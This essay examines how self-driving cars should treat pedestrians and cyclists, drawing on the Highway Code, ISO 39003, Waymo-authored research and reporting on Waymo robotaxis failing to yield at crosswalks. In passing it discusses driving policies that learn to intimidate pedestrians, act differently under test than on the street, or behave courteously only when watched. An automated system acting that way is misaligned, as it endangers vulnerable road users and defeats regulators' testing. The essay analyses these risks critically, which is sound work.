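# How self-driving cars should treat pedestrians and cyclists: courtesy, restraint and conduct when nobody is watching

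## What is asked of a self-driving car around people on foot and on bicycles

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while engaged. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In cities, these cars share the street with vulnerable road users, people in traffic without a vehicle body to protect them, mainly pedestrians and cyclists. Much of the engineering goes into not hitting them. But nearly all encounters between a car and a person on foot end without contact, whether or not a human is driving. In those encounters, the car can still wait or push through, and it can reassure or frighten the person. This everyday conduct is a separate subject from the philosophers' puzzle about whom a car should hit when it must hit somebody, and such encounters are much more common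 than that dilemma.

A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb of a zebra crossing, a British crossing with painted stripes and no traffic lights. A car approaches at 30 mph, and nobody else is about. Under *Using the road*, the part of Britain's Highway Code that covers crossings, the driver should give way while she waits and must give way once she has moved onto the crossing. Drivers are also not to hurry people across by revving the engine or edging forward.

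A self-driving car should show courtesy to a pedestrian at a crossing as well as avoid hitting her. Courtesy means sparing her inconvenience or alarm and letting her see that the car has taken her into account. At 30 mph the car covers about 13.4 metres a second, and its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate. It therefore needs 45 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and 15 metres if it brakes hard, at 6. Either way, it can stop at the line without hurting her. But if it leaves braking until the last 15 metres, it is still doing 30 mph when it is little more than a second away from her, so she can't tell whether it will stop and may well step back.

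A self-driving car drives aggressively when it gains priority by using speed, closeness or threat to make others give way, whether or not a collision was likely. It can still be courteous while driving assertively, which means taking a gap or a turn it has a right to without making others brake, swerve or step back. For example, it can set off promptly once a pedestrian has left the crossing. Rule H3 in the Highway Code's *Introduction* comes close to a working test of the difference. It says that a driver should not turn at a junction if the turn would make a cyclist who is going straight ahead stop or swerve. The test is therefore what the other person had to do. It is imperfect, since a nervous pedestrian may step back from a car that is already slowing for her, but an observer can apply it to a recording without guessing at anybody's intentions.

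The last demand is that the car behave this way when unobserved, which can mean three things. The first is that no other road user is near. Courtesy still matters on a road that appears empty, because the sensors may have missed someone and a child can run out from between parked cars. According to the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should keep to a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, with no exemption for deserted streets.

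When a pedestrian meets a car with no police officer, camera or passer-by nearby, the car is "unobserved", meaning that nobody else is there to report or punish bad driving. She could complain herself, but she may be a child or may have seen only the headlights. Restraint matters most to her in this case, because nothing else protects her from a driver who would rather not wait.

The last sense of "nobody is watching" is that the car is not being tested. If a regulator watches a car stop for a dummy ten times out of ten on a proving ground, the result is useful only if the car behaves the same way on the street. Its behavior can differ even if nobody intended to cheat, because the software may respond to some feature of the test, such as the dummy's outline or the layout of the track.

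### How the car chooses its speed and path

A self-driving car's software decides how to drive in three steps, which it repeats many times a second. First, it uses the raw measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners to perceive what is around the car, such as a person standing still at the kerb 45 metres ahead. Next, it predicts what she might do over the next few seconds, giving a probability to each possibility, such as stepping out, waiting or walking away. Then it chooses a path and a speed for every point along it. The driving policy is the part of the system that turns what the car perceives into this choice. Some developers train one neural network to do all of this, which blurs the boundaries between the steps, but the steps remain useful for working out what went wrong. A car that fails to stop for a pedestrian may have failed to detect her, predicted that she would wait,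 or predicted that she would cross and driven on anyway.

Developers shape the choice in three ways, usually in combination. One is to write rules, for instance that the car must be stationary before the line whenever somebody is on the crossing. Written rules are easy to inspect and test, but they can fail in cases nobody foresaw. A machine learning researcher interviewed for *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021), a study of British road rules and how automation may change them, complained that the driver's handbook contains nothing about people who cross the street on a skateboard.

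They can also write a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path; the driving policy picks the path with the lowest score. Suppose the formula adds one point for every second of delay and a million points for a collision. If the pedestrian will almost certainly stay on the kerb, driving on might carry a one-in-a-million chance of hitting her, which adds one point. Stopping for her takes eight seconds and adds eight points, so the car drives on. The numbers are invented, but any formula like this has the same flaw. It ignores her wait, and it gives a lower score to taking pedestrians' priority the more reliably they give it up.

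An essay from the University of Sydney raises a darker version, in which cars learn from experience that they can intimidate pedestrians and cyclists, and so take priority wherever paths cross. This is conjecture, and the essay describes no car that has done it. Judging by the sum above, though, cars could learn to do this without anything like malice.

Finally, developers can train the policy on recordings of human driving, so that it reproduces what people did in similar situations. This is the obvious way to teach it conduct that nobody has managed to write down, such as how early a considerate driver lifts off the accelerator. But the policy also learns the drivers' bad habits.

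### Law, guidance and custom

Tennant and colleagues sort the rules of the road into four layers. Physics determines what a car can do, so no driving policy can stop one from 30 mph in three metres. Law determines what a car must do, advisory guidance covers what it should do, and custom is what drivers tend to do.

The Highway Code's rules on zebra crossings include both legal requirements, marked "MUST", and advice, marked "should". Breaking a legal requirement is an offence. Nobody is prosecuted just for ignoring advice, though a court may use the lapse as evidence when deciding who was liable. Drivers should give way to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb, but she has a legal right to priority only once she steps onto the crossing.

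Manners and law overlap. The transport minister's foreword to the first Highway Code, in 1931, described the Code as "a code of good manners", as Tennant and colleagues recount, and some of those manners have legal force today. In Britain it is an offence to drive "without reasonable consideration for other road users", so a driver can break the law just by being inconsiderate. The courts judge what counts as reasonable.

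California's rules for makers of self-driving cars mainly concern legal compliance. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by staff of the robotaxi company Waymo, quotes the state's requirement that manufacturers certify that their technology is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local regulations, except where someone's safety requires a departure. Section 21950 of the code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing within a crosswalk, including unmarked crosswalks at intersections. That wording does not obviously cover a person still waiting on the kerb, so a car could comply without ever stopping for her.

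Developers could program the advice and the customs as well, but they would have to define terms that human drivers can leave vague. A human driver can follow "you should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross" without ever deciding what counts as waiting. A programmer has to decide, at least in effect, whether it includes a man who stands one metre from the kerb looking at his phone, or two metres. A computer scientist at a self-driving company told Tennant and colleagues that he found the law incomplete in this way. Courts often settle questions of liability after the event, and he wanted the answer beforehand. The researchers have the opposite concern. They argue that software may make flexible rules rigid and standardise them across places with different habits, and that the people who choose the thresholds will be making traffic policy with little public debate. Both points seem right,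 because some threshold has to exist and a company's engineers have no special standing to set it.

Custom alone is also a poor authority, because motoring interests helped shape it. Motoring organisations advertised in the 1931 Code, and its architect, vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club, urged tolerance for speeding drivers and wanted more control over how pedestrians crossed. Sounding a horn at people was once rude but became normal as cars took over the street.

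### What drivers do and what they ought to do

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri between empirical expectations, which are beliefs from experience about what drivers will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what drivers ought to do. The two often coincide, but speeding is the standard example of where they differ. People expect drivers to exceed the limit, yet also hold that drivers ought to keep to a safe speed, with the posted limit as the reference point.

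In 2024, 43% of cars on free-flowing 30 mph roads broke the limit, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. The measuring sites exclude junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, and the department warns against treating the figure as an estimate for the whole network. It measures how often drivers speed when nothing holds them back, which is more relevant here than a network-wide estimate.

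The normative half is less certain. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 58 American drivers and surveyed more than 16,000. Most thought speed limits were appropriate but often saw no need to follow them strictly. Many focus-group participants treated about 10 mph over the limit as acceptable, and 49% of those surveyed agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit. Many drivers seem to accept an unofficial limit above the posted one, and don't think they are breaking a rule when they keep to it. The researchers classed only 21% as strict compliance advocates. However, the survey asked people for their views as drivers. Speeding also affects pedestrians and cyclists, and the Highway Code notes that inappropriate speeds are intimidating and deter people from walking and cycling.

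A self-driving car can reasonably use the empirical expectation to predict what others will do and the normative one to choose its own speed. If it predicted that every other driver would keep to 30 mph, it would misjudge nearly half of them. A policy trained only on recorded driving conflates the two expectations, because it learns to copy what people do whether or not they should do it.

### Bad treatment without a collision

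A car can disrupt people on foot without hitting them, and collision counts leave this out. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022) studied footage from a small electric vehicle that a human operator drove around a Sydney campus over 14 months, at about 7.6 km/h, in areas that pedestrians and vehicles share without kerbs or signals. People reacted to the vehicle on 304 occasions. In 36% of these, pedestrians changed their path, in 13% people standing nearby made way, and in 7% pedestrians stopped to let it pass. One man turned round, was startled to find the vehicle close behind him, and hurried aside. None of the critical situations that the researchers list ended in contact, so crash statistics would not include them.

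These figures are shares of the people who reacted, so they don't show how many others walked by undisturbed. Moving over for a vehicle is also often ordinary cooperation. Some pedestrians smiled, and a few apologised. The driver's conduct varied too. When a wheelchair user and two helpers blocked a narrow entrance without noticing the vehicle, it waited two and a half minutes, until a passer-by stepped in. It rolled slowly forward behind three people who blocked another path. Both episodes ended safely, but a driver with good manners would want to repeat only the first. A developer who scored them by collisions or time saved would miss this difference.

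### Why a machine changes the question

All of this applies to human drivers too, but an automated fleet runs the same driving policy in every car. A discourteous human driver troubles only the people on his own route. If 2,000 robotaxis each meet 100 pedestrians a day at crossings, and a fault in their policy shows up once in 10,000 meetings, it will frighten 20 people a day in the same way. Those people may all belong to one group, such as children or people in wheelchairs. Once somebody finds the fault, though, a single correction can reach every car.

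The car also does not fear a fine, whereas human drivers evidently do. In *New Research Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal* (2026), a summary of the Steinbach survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 79% gave avoiding a ticket as a reason to slow down, and 72% gave avoiding a crash. In Britain, 70% of cars on 30 mph roads exceeded the limit at 5am, as Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT* reports from the same 2024 data. Emptier roads and the low risk of being caught may explain part of that. A self-driving car isn't tempted by either, but if it learned from recordings of drivers who were, it could still speed at 5am because cars in its training data did so in the dark, even if it had no representation of police or penalties. A penalty can therefore influence only the company, and only if somebody finds out about the speeding.

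Finding out how a self-driving car treated a pedestrian should be easier than it is with a human driver, because the car keeps a record. Its sensors log the pedestrian's position, when the car braked and how far away it stopped, even when there are no witnesses. A pedestrian alone at a zebra crossing therefore has better evidence than she would have against a human driver, but the log belongs to the company whose car frightened her.

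## ISO 39003: respect and kindness written as driving rules

In July 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published *Road traffic safety (RTS)*, better known as ISO 39003. The standard gives guidance on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles, including courtesy. ISO's technical committee on road traffic safety management wrote the text and knew of no earlier international standard on driving policy and ethical behaviour.

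The standard applies to "level 5" vehicles, which can drive themselves wherever and whenever a human driver could. Robotaxis are level 4 because they drive only in areas their operators have chosen, so the standard does not strictly cover them. This exclusion matters less because the standard is not binding. It contains no requirements about what a car should decide, developers certify their own compliance, and they may replace its values and principles with their own. A company that claims compliance should assess its own ethics "where appropriate and desirable". It may do this in-house if it explains how independent the assessors are, and the committee recommends an encouraging tone for the report.

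### From values to rules

The committee starts from seven values, most of them taken from the United Nations. It ranks human dignity first and safety fifth, although road safety is the purpose of the whole framework. Eleven principles then apply the values to driving. Under principle P7, a car should avoid or minimise legal conduct that others may see as taking what is theirs. Under P1, it should slow down a little at an unsignalled pedestrian crossing, even when nobody is in sight, out of reverence for what the crossing means.

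The next step is a set of maxims, general rules that each name an action, the conditions for it and its purpose. The committee borrows the idea from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The last step is to derive "driving action policies" from the maxims. The standard defines such a policy as an algorithmic statement that must evaluate as true before the car acts, so that the policy can stop the planning software from carrying out an unethical manoeuvre.

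Suppose a developer considers the maxim that, to save time, a car should roll towards a waiting pedestrian whenever she will probably stay on the kerb. This fails at least three of the committee's eight checks. If every car did it, pedestrians' priority would mean nothing. It also takes advantage of her predictable caution, and no driver would accept it after changing places with her. A simple cost function can favour the manoeuvre because she is likely to give way, but under Kant's test, relying on her to do so counts against the car.

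The committee compares inching towards vulnerable road users to getting rich by any means safe for oneself. A strong person can follow that rule without contradicting himself, but nobody would want to live among people who all followed it.

### What the rules ask of the car

Clause 7.4 of the standard sets out the driving action policies, numbered DR1 to DR13. Under DR2, the easiest to apply, a car should take no unnecessary action that makes other road users change speed or swerve. Compliance depends on what the other road user had to do, as it does under Rule H3 of the Highway Code.

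The committee calls DR4 the "act in kindness" policy, but its wording only requires the car to drive defensively and cautiously and not to put its own efficiency first. The surrounding text also suggests that a car attempt at least one kind act on every trip, such as supporting a vulnerable road user's journey. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote DR4 differently, perhaps from an earlier draft, as a rule to show respect and kindness to other road users. Kindness would need a definition before engineers could measure it, unlike caution, which they can measure in speeds and gaps.

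The standard also covers how safe people feel. A car should not brake in front of vulnerable road users in a way that reduces the safety margin they perceive, except in an unpredictable emergency. It also should not inch into the space they regard as safe. A car that always stops at the line before a zebra crossing would still break the braking rule if it braked hard at the last moment.

Under DR8-a, the car should acknowledge, communicate with and respect every entity in the road space. It should yield even to someone acting illegally, and accept the delay. At a crossing, it should not harass pedestrians or creep forward to signal its intention to set off. The committee does not specify how a car should communicate, but it points out elsewhere that people already infer something from the way a car brakes, and that elderly people may interpret it more cautiously than others.

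Two rules cover driving when nobody seems to be around. Under DR3, the car should be ready for other vehicles to appear suddenly, even when none are nearby. The rule mentions only vehicles, but the committee's explanation adds that a car should not disregard pedestrian crossings on a deserted highway in the middle of the night. Under DR8-b, which is more general, the car should behave respectfully and properly even "when no one is watching" and even when the law does not require it to. It should also act in a way that is "optically" correct, which seems to mean that its behaviour should look right to an observer.

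These rules cover an empty road and, by implication, a street where nobody could report the car. They do not mention a car that behaves differently under test. The committee recommends checking the policies during design, when verifying the software, and against how the car drives and how others perceive it. It does not recommend comparing the car's conduct on and off the proving ground. For developers who break the rules, the committee relies on penalties and the embarrassment of being caught on camera, both of which work only if somebody is watching.

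The committee commits to tracing every policy back to a maxim, principles and values. By that method, the standard's rules on kindness and respect have the least support. The committee traces DR4 only to a maxim and gives no maxim, principle or value for DR8-a and DR8-b. The other policies have all three.

### Why it matters how a car looks

Two philosophers give a better reason than public relations to care about being "optically correct". Sarah Buss, in *Appearing Respectful* (1999), argues that manners have a moral function of their own, because politeness is how people directly acknowledge that others deserve respect. Someone whom everybody treats rudely has a complaint even if nobody injures or cheats them. Cheshire Calhoun, in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000), argues that civility is a form of communication, in which a person displays respect, tolerance or consideration in a way that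 others can recognise. Civility therefore depends on shared conventions, and even a sincere gesture of respect is not civil if nobody else understands it.

The late-braking car has taken the pedestrian into account by detecting her and planning to stop, but she has no way of knowing this. Human drivers conventionally slow down early to show a pedestrian that they will stop. On Calhoun's view, that is a reason for the car to do so too, even if its brakes are good enough to make late braking safe. Calhoun's view also implies that courtesy varies from place to place. The committee accepts this, noting that in some countries drivers usually yield at crossings and in others pedestrians do.

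One objection is that a car has no attitudes to display, so a car that slows for a pedestrian does not respect her. The committee seems to agree. In an annex on responsibility, it argues that a machine cannot, at least with current technology, bear responsibility for human beings, and that passengers are ultimately just objects to it. Read literally, this conflicts with DR8-b, which grounds the car's respect in "duty" and gives the car a role as a member of the community.

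Respect makes more sense as an attitude of the people who built the car than of the car itself. A ramp beside a flight of steps has no attitudes, but a town that builds one shows consideration for people in wheelchairs. Similarly, a company whose cars slow early for a pedestrian treats her as worth a few seconds of its passengers' time, while one whose cars nose forward treats her as an obstacle. A car can therefore convey respect without having any. This holds even if the car learned to slow early from recordings and nobody wrote a rule for it, as long as the company checked for the behaviour and chose to keep it.

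The display also has to be true. When a human driver slows down and looks at a pedestrian, she infers that he has seen her and will let her cross. A self-driving car should slow in the same way only if it has detected her and plans to stop. This complicates principle P1, because a car that slows at every crossing out of reverence will also slow when its sensors have missed a pedestrian, who may then think it is safe to step out. Slowing may still be worthwhile because it gives the car more time to react, but slowing as a precaution should look different from yielding.

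Neither philosopher's argument explains why a car should be courteous on a road that really is empty, since a display needs an audience. DR3 is based on a better reason, which is that the road may only look empty. The committee also appeals to virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character. A human driver who ignores crossings at three in the morning may become careless about them during the day. Fixed software does not pick up bad habits this way, though it can learn them from recordings. And if a car were courteous only when it detected witnesses, a pedestrian could not take its courtesy as a sign of regard for her.

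### Whether a developer could use the rules

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues praise the principles but think that together they offer little practical guidance. The standard's own definition of a policy is a fair test of this criticism. DR6 allows a lane change only into an empty "slot", and a programmer can turn that into a true-or-false statement by choosing a minimum length for the slot. No similar measurement would show whether the car respects every entity in the road space, as DR8-a requires.

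The committee does recommend writing rules as "bright lines", which make it easy to tell whether a car has complied. One example is to stop for a vulnerable road user who is stopping, even if there is room to pass. Another is an exception that lets a car edge into a congested roundabout after waiting more than five minutes. The car might then make amends by letting the driver it cut in front of go ahead. But the committee draws no such line for respect or kindness, so the criticism still applies to the two values that matter most here.

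The standard also contradicts itself. DR12 says that a car should limit harm to other road users even if this means breaking traffic law. But its maxim is to act in a way that does not surprise others, and the committee explains that illegal acts would be unforeseeable and so should not be allowed. One of the standard's eight checks is meant to catch contradictions between maxims, but none compares a policy with the maxim behind it.

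Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also complain that DR8-b does not tell a developer what to do when looking right conflicts with being safest. In their example, a driver whose insurance premium depends on how often they brake hard may hesitate to do so even when it would prevent a collision. A car built to look calm could have the same fault. The standard's passage on braking partly addresses this problem by making an exception for emergencies. But DR8-b has no exception, and a developer who turned to the ranked values for guidance would find safety below social progress.

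### Drivership

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues propose their own account of good driving, called Drivership. It builds on Roadmanship, a concept that Fraade-Blanar and others introduced in 2018 for the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create. Roadmanship concerns only safety, and its measures include hard braking and time-to-collision, the seconds left before two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. Drivership also covers manners, requiring drivers to meet society's expectations of how they should behave, as far as physics and technology allow.

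Some of these expectations are "safety-centric" and concern behaviour that directly affects the chance of an injury. Others are "socially aware" and concern behaviour with no clear or immediate risk of injury, such as a manoeuvre that another driver regards as cutting in. Discourteous driving can still count as good if it is safe, but unsafe driving never can, however courteous it is.

The first half of that is right. A car might stop on a road with two lanes in each direction and flash its lights to invite a pedestrian across, while blocking her from the view of a driver coming up in the next lane. The gesture is kind, but it could get her hit by a car she cannot see.

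It is harder to accept that safe driving can be good no matter how discourteous it is. The paper also discusses safety cases, in which a developer argues from evidence that its system is safe enough to use. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want developers to keep analysing bad manners that carry no risk of harm, but they don't regard such lapses alone as enough evidence of a safety problem. This distinction is convenient for developers, and four of the seven authors work for one, Waymo, while the other three are at universities. The distinction is also reasonable, since a long list of minor rudeness could make it harder to notice the few events that nearly killed someone. But bad manners can do harm without a collision. Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, point out that near misses can discourage people from walking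 and cycling.

Unlike ISO 39003, drivership comes with measurements. One of them, a model of surprise, fits the maxim about being unsurprising. It compares what other road users would have predicted with what the car did. A simple score of this kind is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that an observer gave to the car's action. If a pedestrian is 90% sure that a car will slow down, slowing scores about 0.15 and driving on scores about 3.3.

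The weakness is that the score depends on empirical expectations. In a city where drivers hardly ever stop, she may put the chance of slowing at 10%, which reverses the figures and makes driving on the unsurprising choice. A developer who wanted courteous cars would have to combine this score with a standard of what drivers ought to do.

### What specialists expect in ordinary traffic

The standard reflects the views of one committee. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, about everyday situations in which people's interests conflict and no choice is clearly best. The researchers asked open questions, such as what a self-driving car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds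 of reason.

Five of the specialists gave reasons that the researchers classed as "social legitimacy", the idea that a car should act in ways that others see as fair, courteous and appropriate. One argued that the car must not appear threatening. Another thought that stopping at a red light with no hazard present shows integrity and respect for shared norms, a view close to DR8-b. The questions did not ask specifically about courtesy, so the other 13 may well have agreed. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then referrals, so the numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

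The committee would have cars give way even when this slows them down, but one specialist warned that unnecessary stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers. One specialist wanted cars to adapt their yielding to local custom, and another wanted them to keep to the law where local habits are unsafe. A car could do both by following local custom on who goes first at a narrow gap, but stopping at red lights even where local drivers don't.

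The researchers also described a car behind a cyclist who was riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbade overtaking, the oncoming lane was empty, and the passenger had a meeting to get to. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. DR8-b allows little of that flexibility, because it calls for respect for all traffic laws whether or not anybody is watching.

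The ISO committee used the 2017 report of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The standard quotes the commission's warning against degrading people to mere elements of a network, and gives the example of a car kept waiting 20 minutes in a side road because that suits the traffic as a whole. The warning could also apply to leaving a pedestrian standing on the kerb to keep cars moving. In 2020, an expert group for the European Commission recommended how to distribute risk in crash dilemmas. Suryana and colleagues object that these recommendations assume an unavoidable crash and so do not fully address routine driving.

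### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has gone further than guidance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle may operate as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to travel both safely and legally. The Act also requires a Statement of Safety Principles to guide the decision. Lewis Silkin's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with them than without.

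The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. It contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation closed on 9 September. A ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the behaviour of careful and competent drivers under five themes:

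- vehicle control
- anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards
- obeying traffic rules
- interaction with other road users
- adapting to road conditions

Courtesy could count as part of interaction with other road users, but the Act's standard is a level of safety, so a car that alarms pedestrians without endangering them might meet it. The requirement to travel legally may protect pedestrians more, because inconsiderate driving is an offence. Ricci and colleagues quote more explicit principles from Thatcham, a research centre that works with insurers, under which a self-driving car should show "consideration and courtesy for other road users".

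Engineers have also found it hard to define a careful and competent driver in numbers. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping includes two computer models of how such a driver reacts to danger. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues report that when other researchers compared the models with recordings of real drivers, one model generally reacted later than the drivers and the other earlier. The regulation's scenarios involve other vehicles cutting in, pulling out or braking ahead, and none includes a pedestrian waiting to cross.

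The British government has at least asked the public what "careful and competent" driving means to them. It published that research, which also covered how people understand safety, alongside its draft principles, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Under the finished principles, a minister can keep a car off the road by refusing to authorise it, whereas ISO 39003 gives its readers no such power.

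## Waymo at the crosswalk: from hesitant to assertive

In December 2024, *Washington Post* technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler published videos of Waymo's robotaxis driving past him at a crosswalk he uses to get to work and take his children to the park. The crosswalk has white stripes and a small median, and it crosses a busy San Francisco road with a 35 mph speed limit. Fowler would step onto the stripes, look at the approaching car and wait to see if it stopped. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes his count of more than a dozen Waymos that failed to yield within a week.

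Fowler tried to cross in front of Waymos more than 20 times, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, and the car stopped about three times in ten. He couldn't work out what made the difference. Crossing in heavy traffic, in light traffic, with a second person, or with one foot out each worked only sometimes. Darting into the road did make the cars stop. No Waymo hit him, and he acknowledged that many human drivers don't stop either.

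Fowler argued that California law requires a car to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. He had already taken a step off the kerb, so he had a stronger claim under Section 21950 of the Vehicle Code than someone still waiting on it. He then stood still, but only to see whether the car would stop. Waymo could argue that he was therefore not crossing, though it would be odd for the law to protect him only if he didn't check. Phil Koopman, who researches self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the cars should be stopping.

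Waymo faced little risk of a serious traffic ticket at the time. Human drivers who fail to yield can be ticketed, but Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, quotes Fowler's complaint that a computer driver in California could not yet get a meaningful ticket.

### Guessing whether a pedestrian will cross

Waymo did not admit to breaking the law, but it acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians. It said the cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and account for the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might also drive on if the cars beside it are not yielding.

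The problem with the first part of this answer is that a careful pedestrian decides what to do by watching the car. She steps out, stops and looks. The software treats her stopping as a sign that she isn't about to cross, so the car drives on and she stays where she is. The prediction turns out to be correct, but only because the car drove on. If engineers scored the predictor by comparing its forecasts with what pedestrians then did, most of Fowler's failed crossings would count as correct predictions. This also rewards the wrong behaviour, because darting out was the reliable way to get across.

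Waymo's point about neighbouring cars is stronger, since a stopped car can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next lane. Koopman replied that a Waymo could encourage other drivers to stop by stopping conspicuously for people on the crosswalk. Which effect is larger at a given site depends on how many drivers in the next lane also stop, which observers could count.

### Measuring how often cars yield

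A yielding rate is the number of drivers who yielded divided by the number who had a fair chance to. The second number is harder to count because some cars are too close to stop comfortably. At 35 mph, a car travels 15.6 metres a second. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is only 30 metres away, stopping in time requires braking at about 4 metres per second squared even with an instant reaction, and carrying on may be the sensible choice. At 100 metres, the driver has enough room to stop comfortably.

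Traffic researchers deal with this by staging the crossings. They mark a line at a fixed distance before the crosswalk, and a trained pedestrian steps off the kerb just as a car reaches the line. The pedestrian follows a script, such as putting one foot on the stripes, looking towards the car without waving, and stepping back if it doesn't slow. An observer records whether the car let the pedestrian go first. To compare robotaxis with human drivers, the researchers would use the same procedure for both, at the same crosswalk and times of day.

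The script matters because human drivers respond to who is crossing. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) analyses data from intersections without signals, where drivers yielded to about 54% of pedestrians with pushchairs or small children, and to between 17% and 25% of people on bicycles or scooters, or walking a bicycle. They yielded to groups of more than two pedestrians 51% of the time, and slower drivers yielded more often. If a test sent a parent with a pushchair out in front of human drivers and a lone adult out in front of robotaxis, the difference in yielding would mostly reflect the pushchair.

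Fowler's test falls well short of this standard. He kept to one crosswalk, and others can check what happened in his videos. But he didn't fix the distance at which he stepped out, he varied how he stepped and who was with him, and he seems not to have counted human drivers in the same way. With six stops in only 20 tries, the true stopping rate at that crosswalk could plausibly lie anywhere between 15% and 52%, even if the tries were independent.

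Still, the test was enough to support his main claim that Waymos often drove past a person standing on a marked crosswalk, but not to show whether they did so more often than human drivers. Researchers would need roughly 90 staged crossings with Waymos and 90 with human drivers to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 50% with reasonable reliability. That would be a modest study, but nobody appears to have published one for Waymo.

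The closest independent work is an observational study, *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025). It used recordings from 12 overhead cameras at four signalised intersections in Washington, D.C., to compare automated and human-driven cars turning left near pedestrians, bicycles and scooters. The automated cars generally began slowing earlier and kept a longer time-to-collision. But they also had more encounters in which the car and the other person passed the closest point between their paths within five seconds of each other. The automated cars seem to have approached cautiously but then gone through with a smaller margin.

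Elayan and Kontar also searched for pedestrians who walked, slowed down and then sped up while a turning car was within 15 metres. They found 14 cases with human drivers and nine with automated cars. In several of the nine, the pedestrian began to slow as the car entered the intersection, although the car had made no sudden movement. The researchers suggest that the car's steady speed gave no sign that it would yield, whereas human drivers often slowed visibly near the stop line. On 15 occasions, an automated car entered a crosswalk zone while someone was still crossing.

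It is hard to judge from these counts. The data contain only 28 automated-vehicle IDs, and nine cases of hesitation mean little without the number of encounters in which nobody hesitated. Turning left at a traffic light is also a different task from stopping for someone on an open road.

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) uses a larger set of pedestrian encounters from six American cities, 411 with a test car that had conspicuous sensors and 2,404 with other vehicles. But it includes only encounters in which the pedestrian and vehicle were, for at least one second, on course to collide within five seconds. That suits a study of how people escape danger, but it would bias a study of courtesy because cars that slowed in good time tend to be excluded.

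### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo's cars had long been known for excessive politeness. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how they would wait at a stop sign for a car that had arrived at the same moment. One regular passenger avoided taking them downtown after being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

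By late 2025 the cars' driving style had changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, he said a Waymo would now cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery truck blocking the lane, as a human driver would.

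Marc Schreiber was walking to the gym and had just passed in front of a waiting Waymo at a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. Surprised, he guessed, correctly, that Waymo had changed the software. Judged by what it required of him, the car did nothing wrong, since he didn't have to stop or step aside. But he was still on the crosswalk when the car started up behind him. The manoeuvre was assertive but not courteous, because waiting until he reached the kerb would have spared him the alarm and delayed the passenger by a few seconds.

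Bindley also collected reports of rule-breaking, such as a lane change without a signal and a rolling stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. In September 2025 the police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. California has since adopted rules that let officers issue citations to the company operating the car, according to SFist, a local news site.

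These are anecdotes, and Fowler made his videos a year before Ludwick's statement, so they don't support a clean switch from hesitant to assertive driving in 2025. Some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools. A car can drive too cautiously behind a parked van and too aggressively at a crosswalk on the same trip, because the two situations require different decisions.

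The case for assertiveness is still serious. San Francisco had already had years of trouble with robotaxis that held up traffic. Fortune (2023) reported "traffic mayhem" from Waymo and its General Motors-owned rival, Cruise, when both were still starting up. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. A stopped car blocks cyclists and buses as well as other cars.

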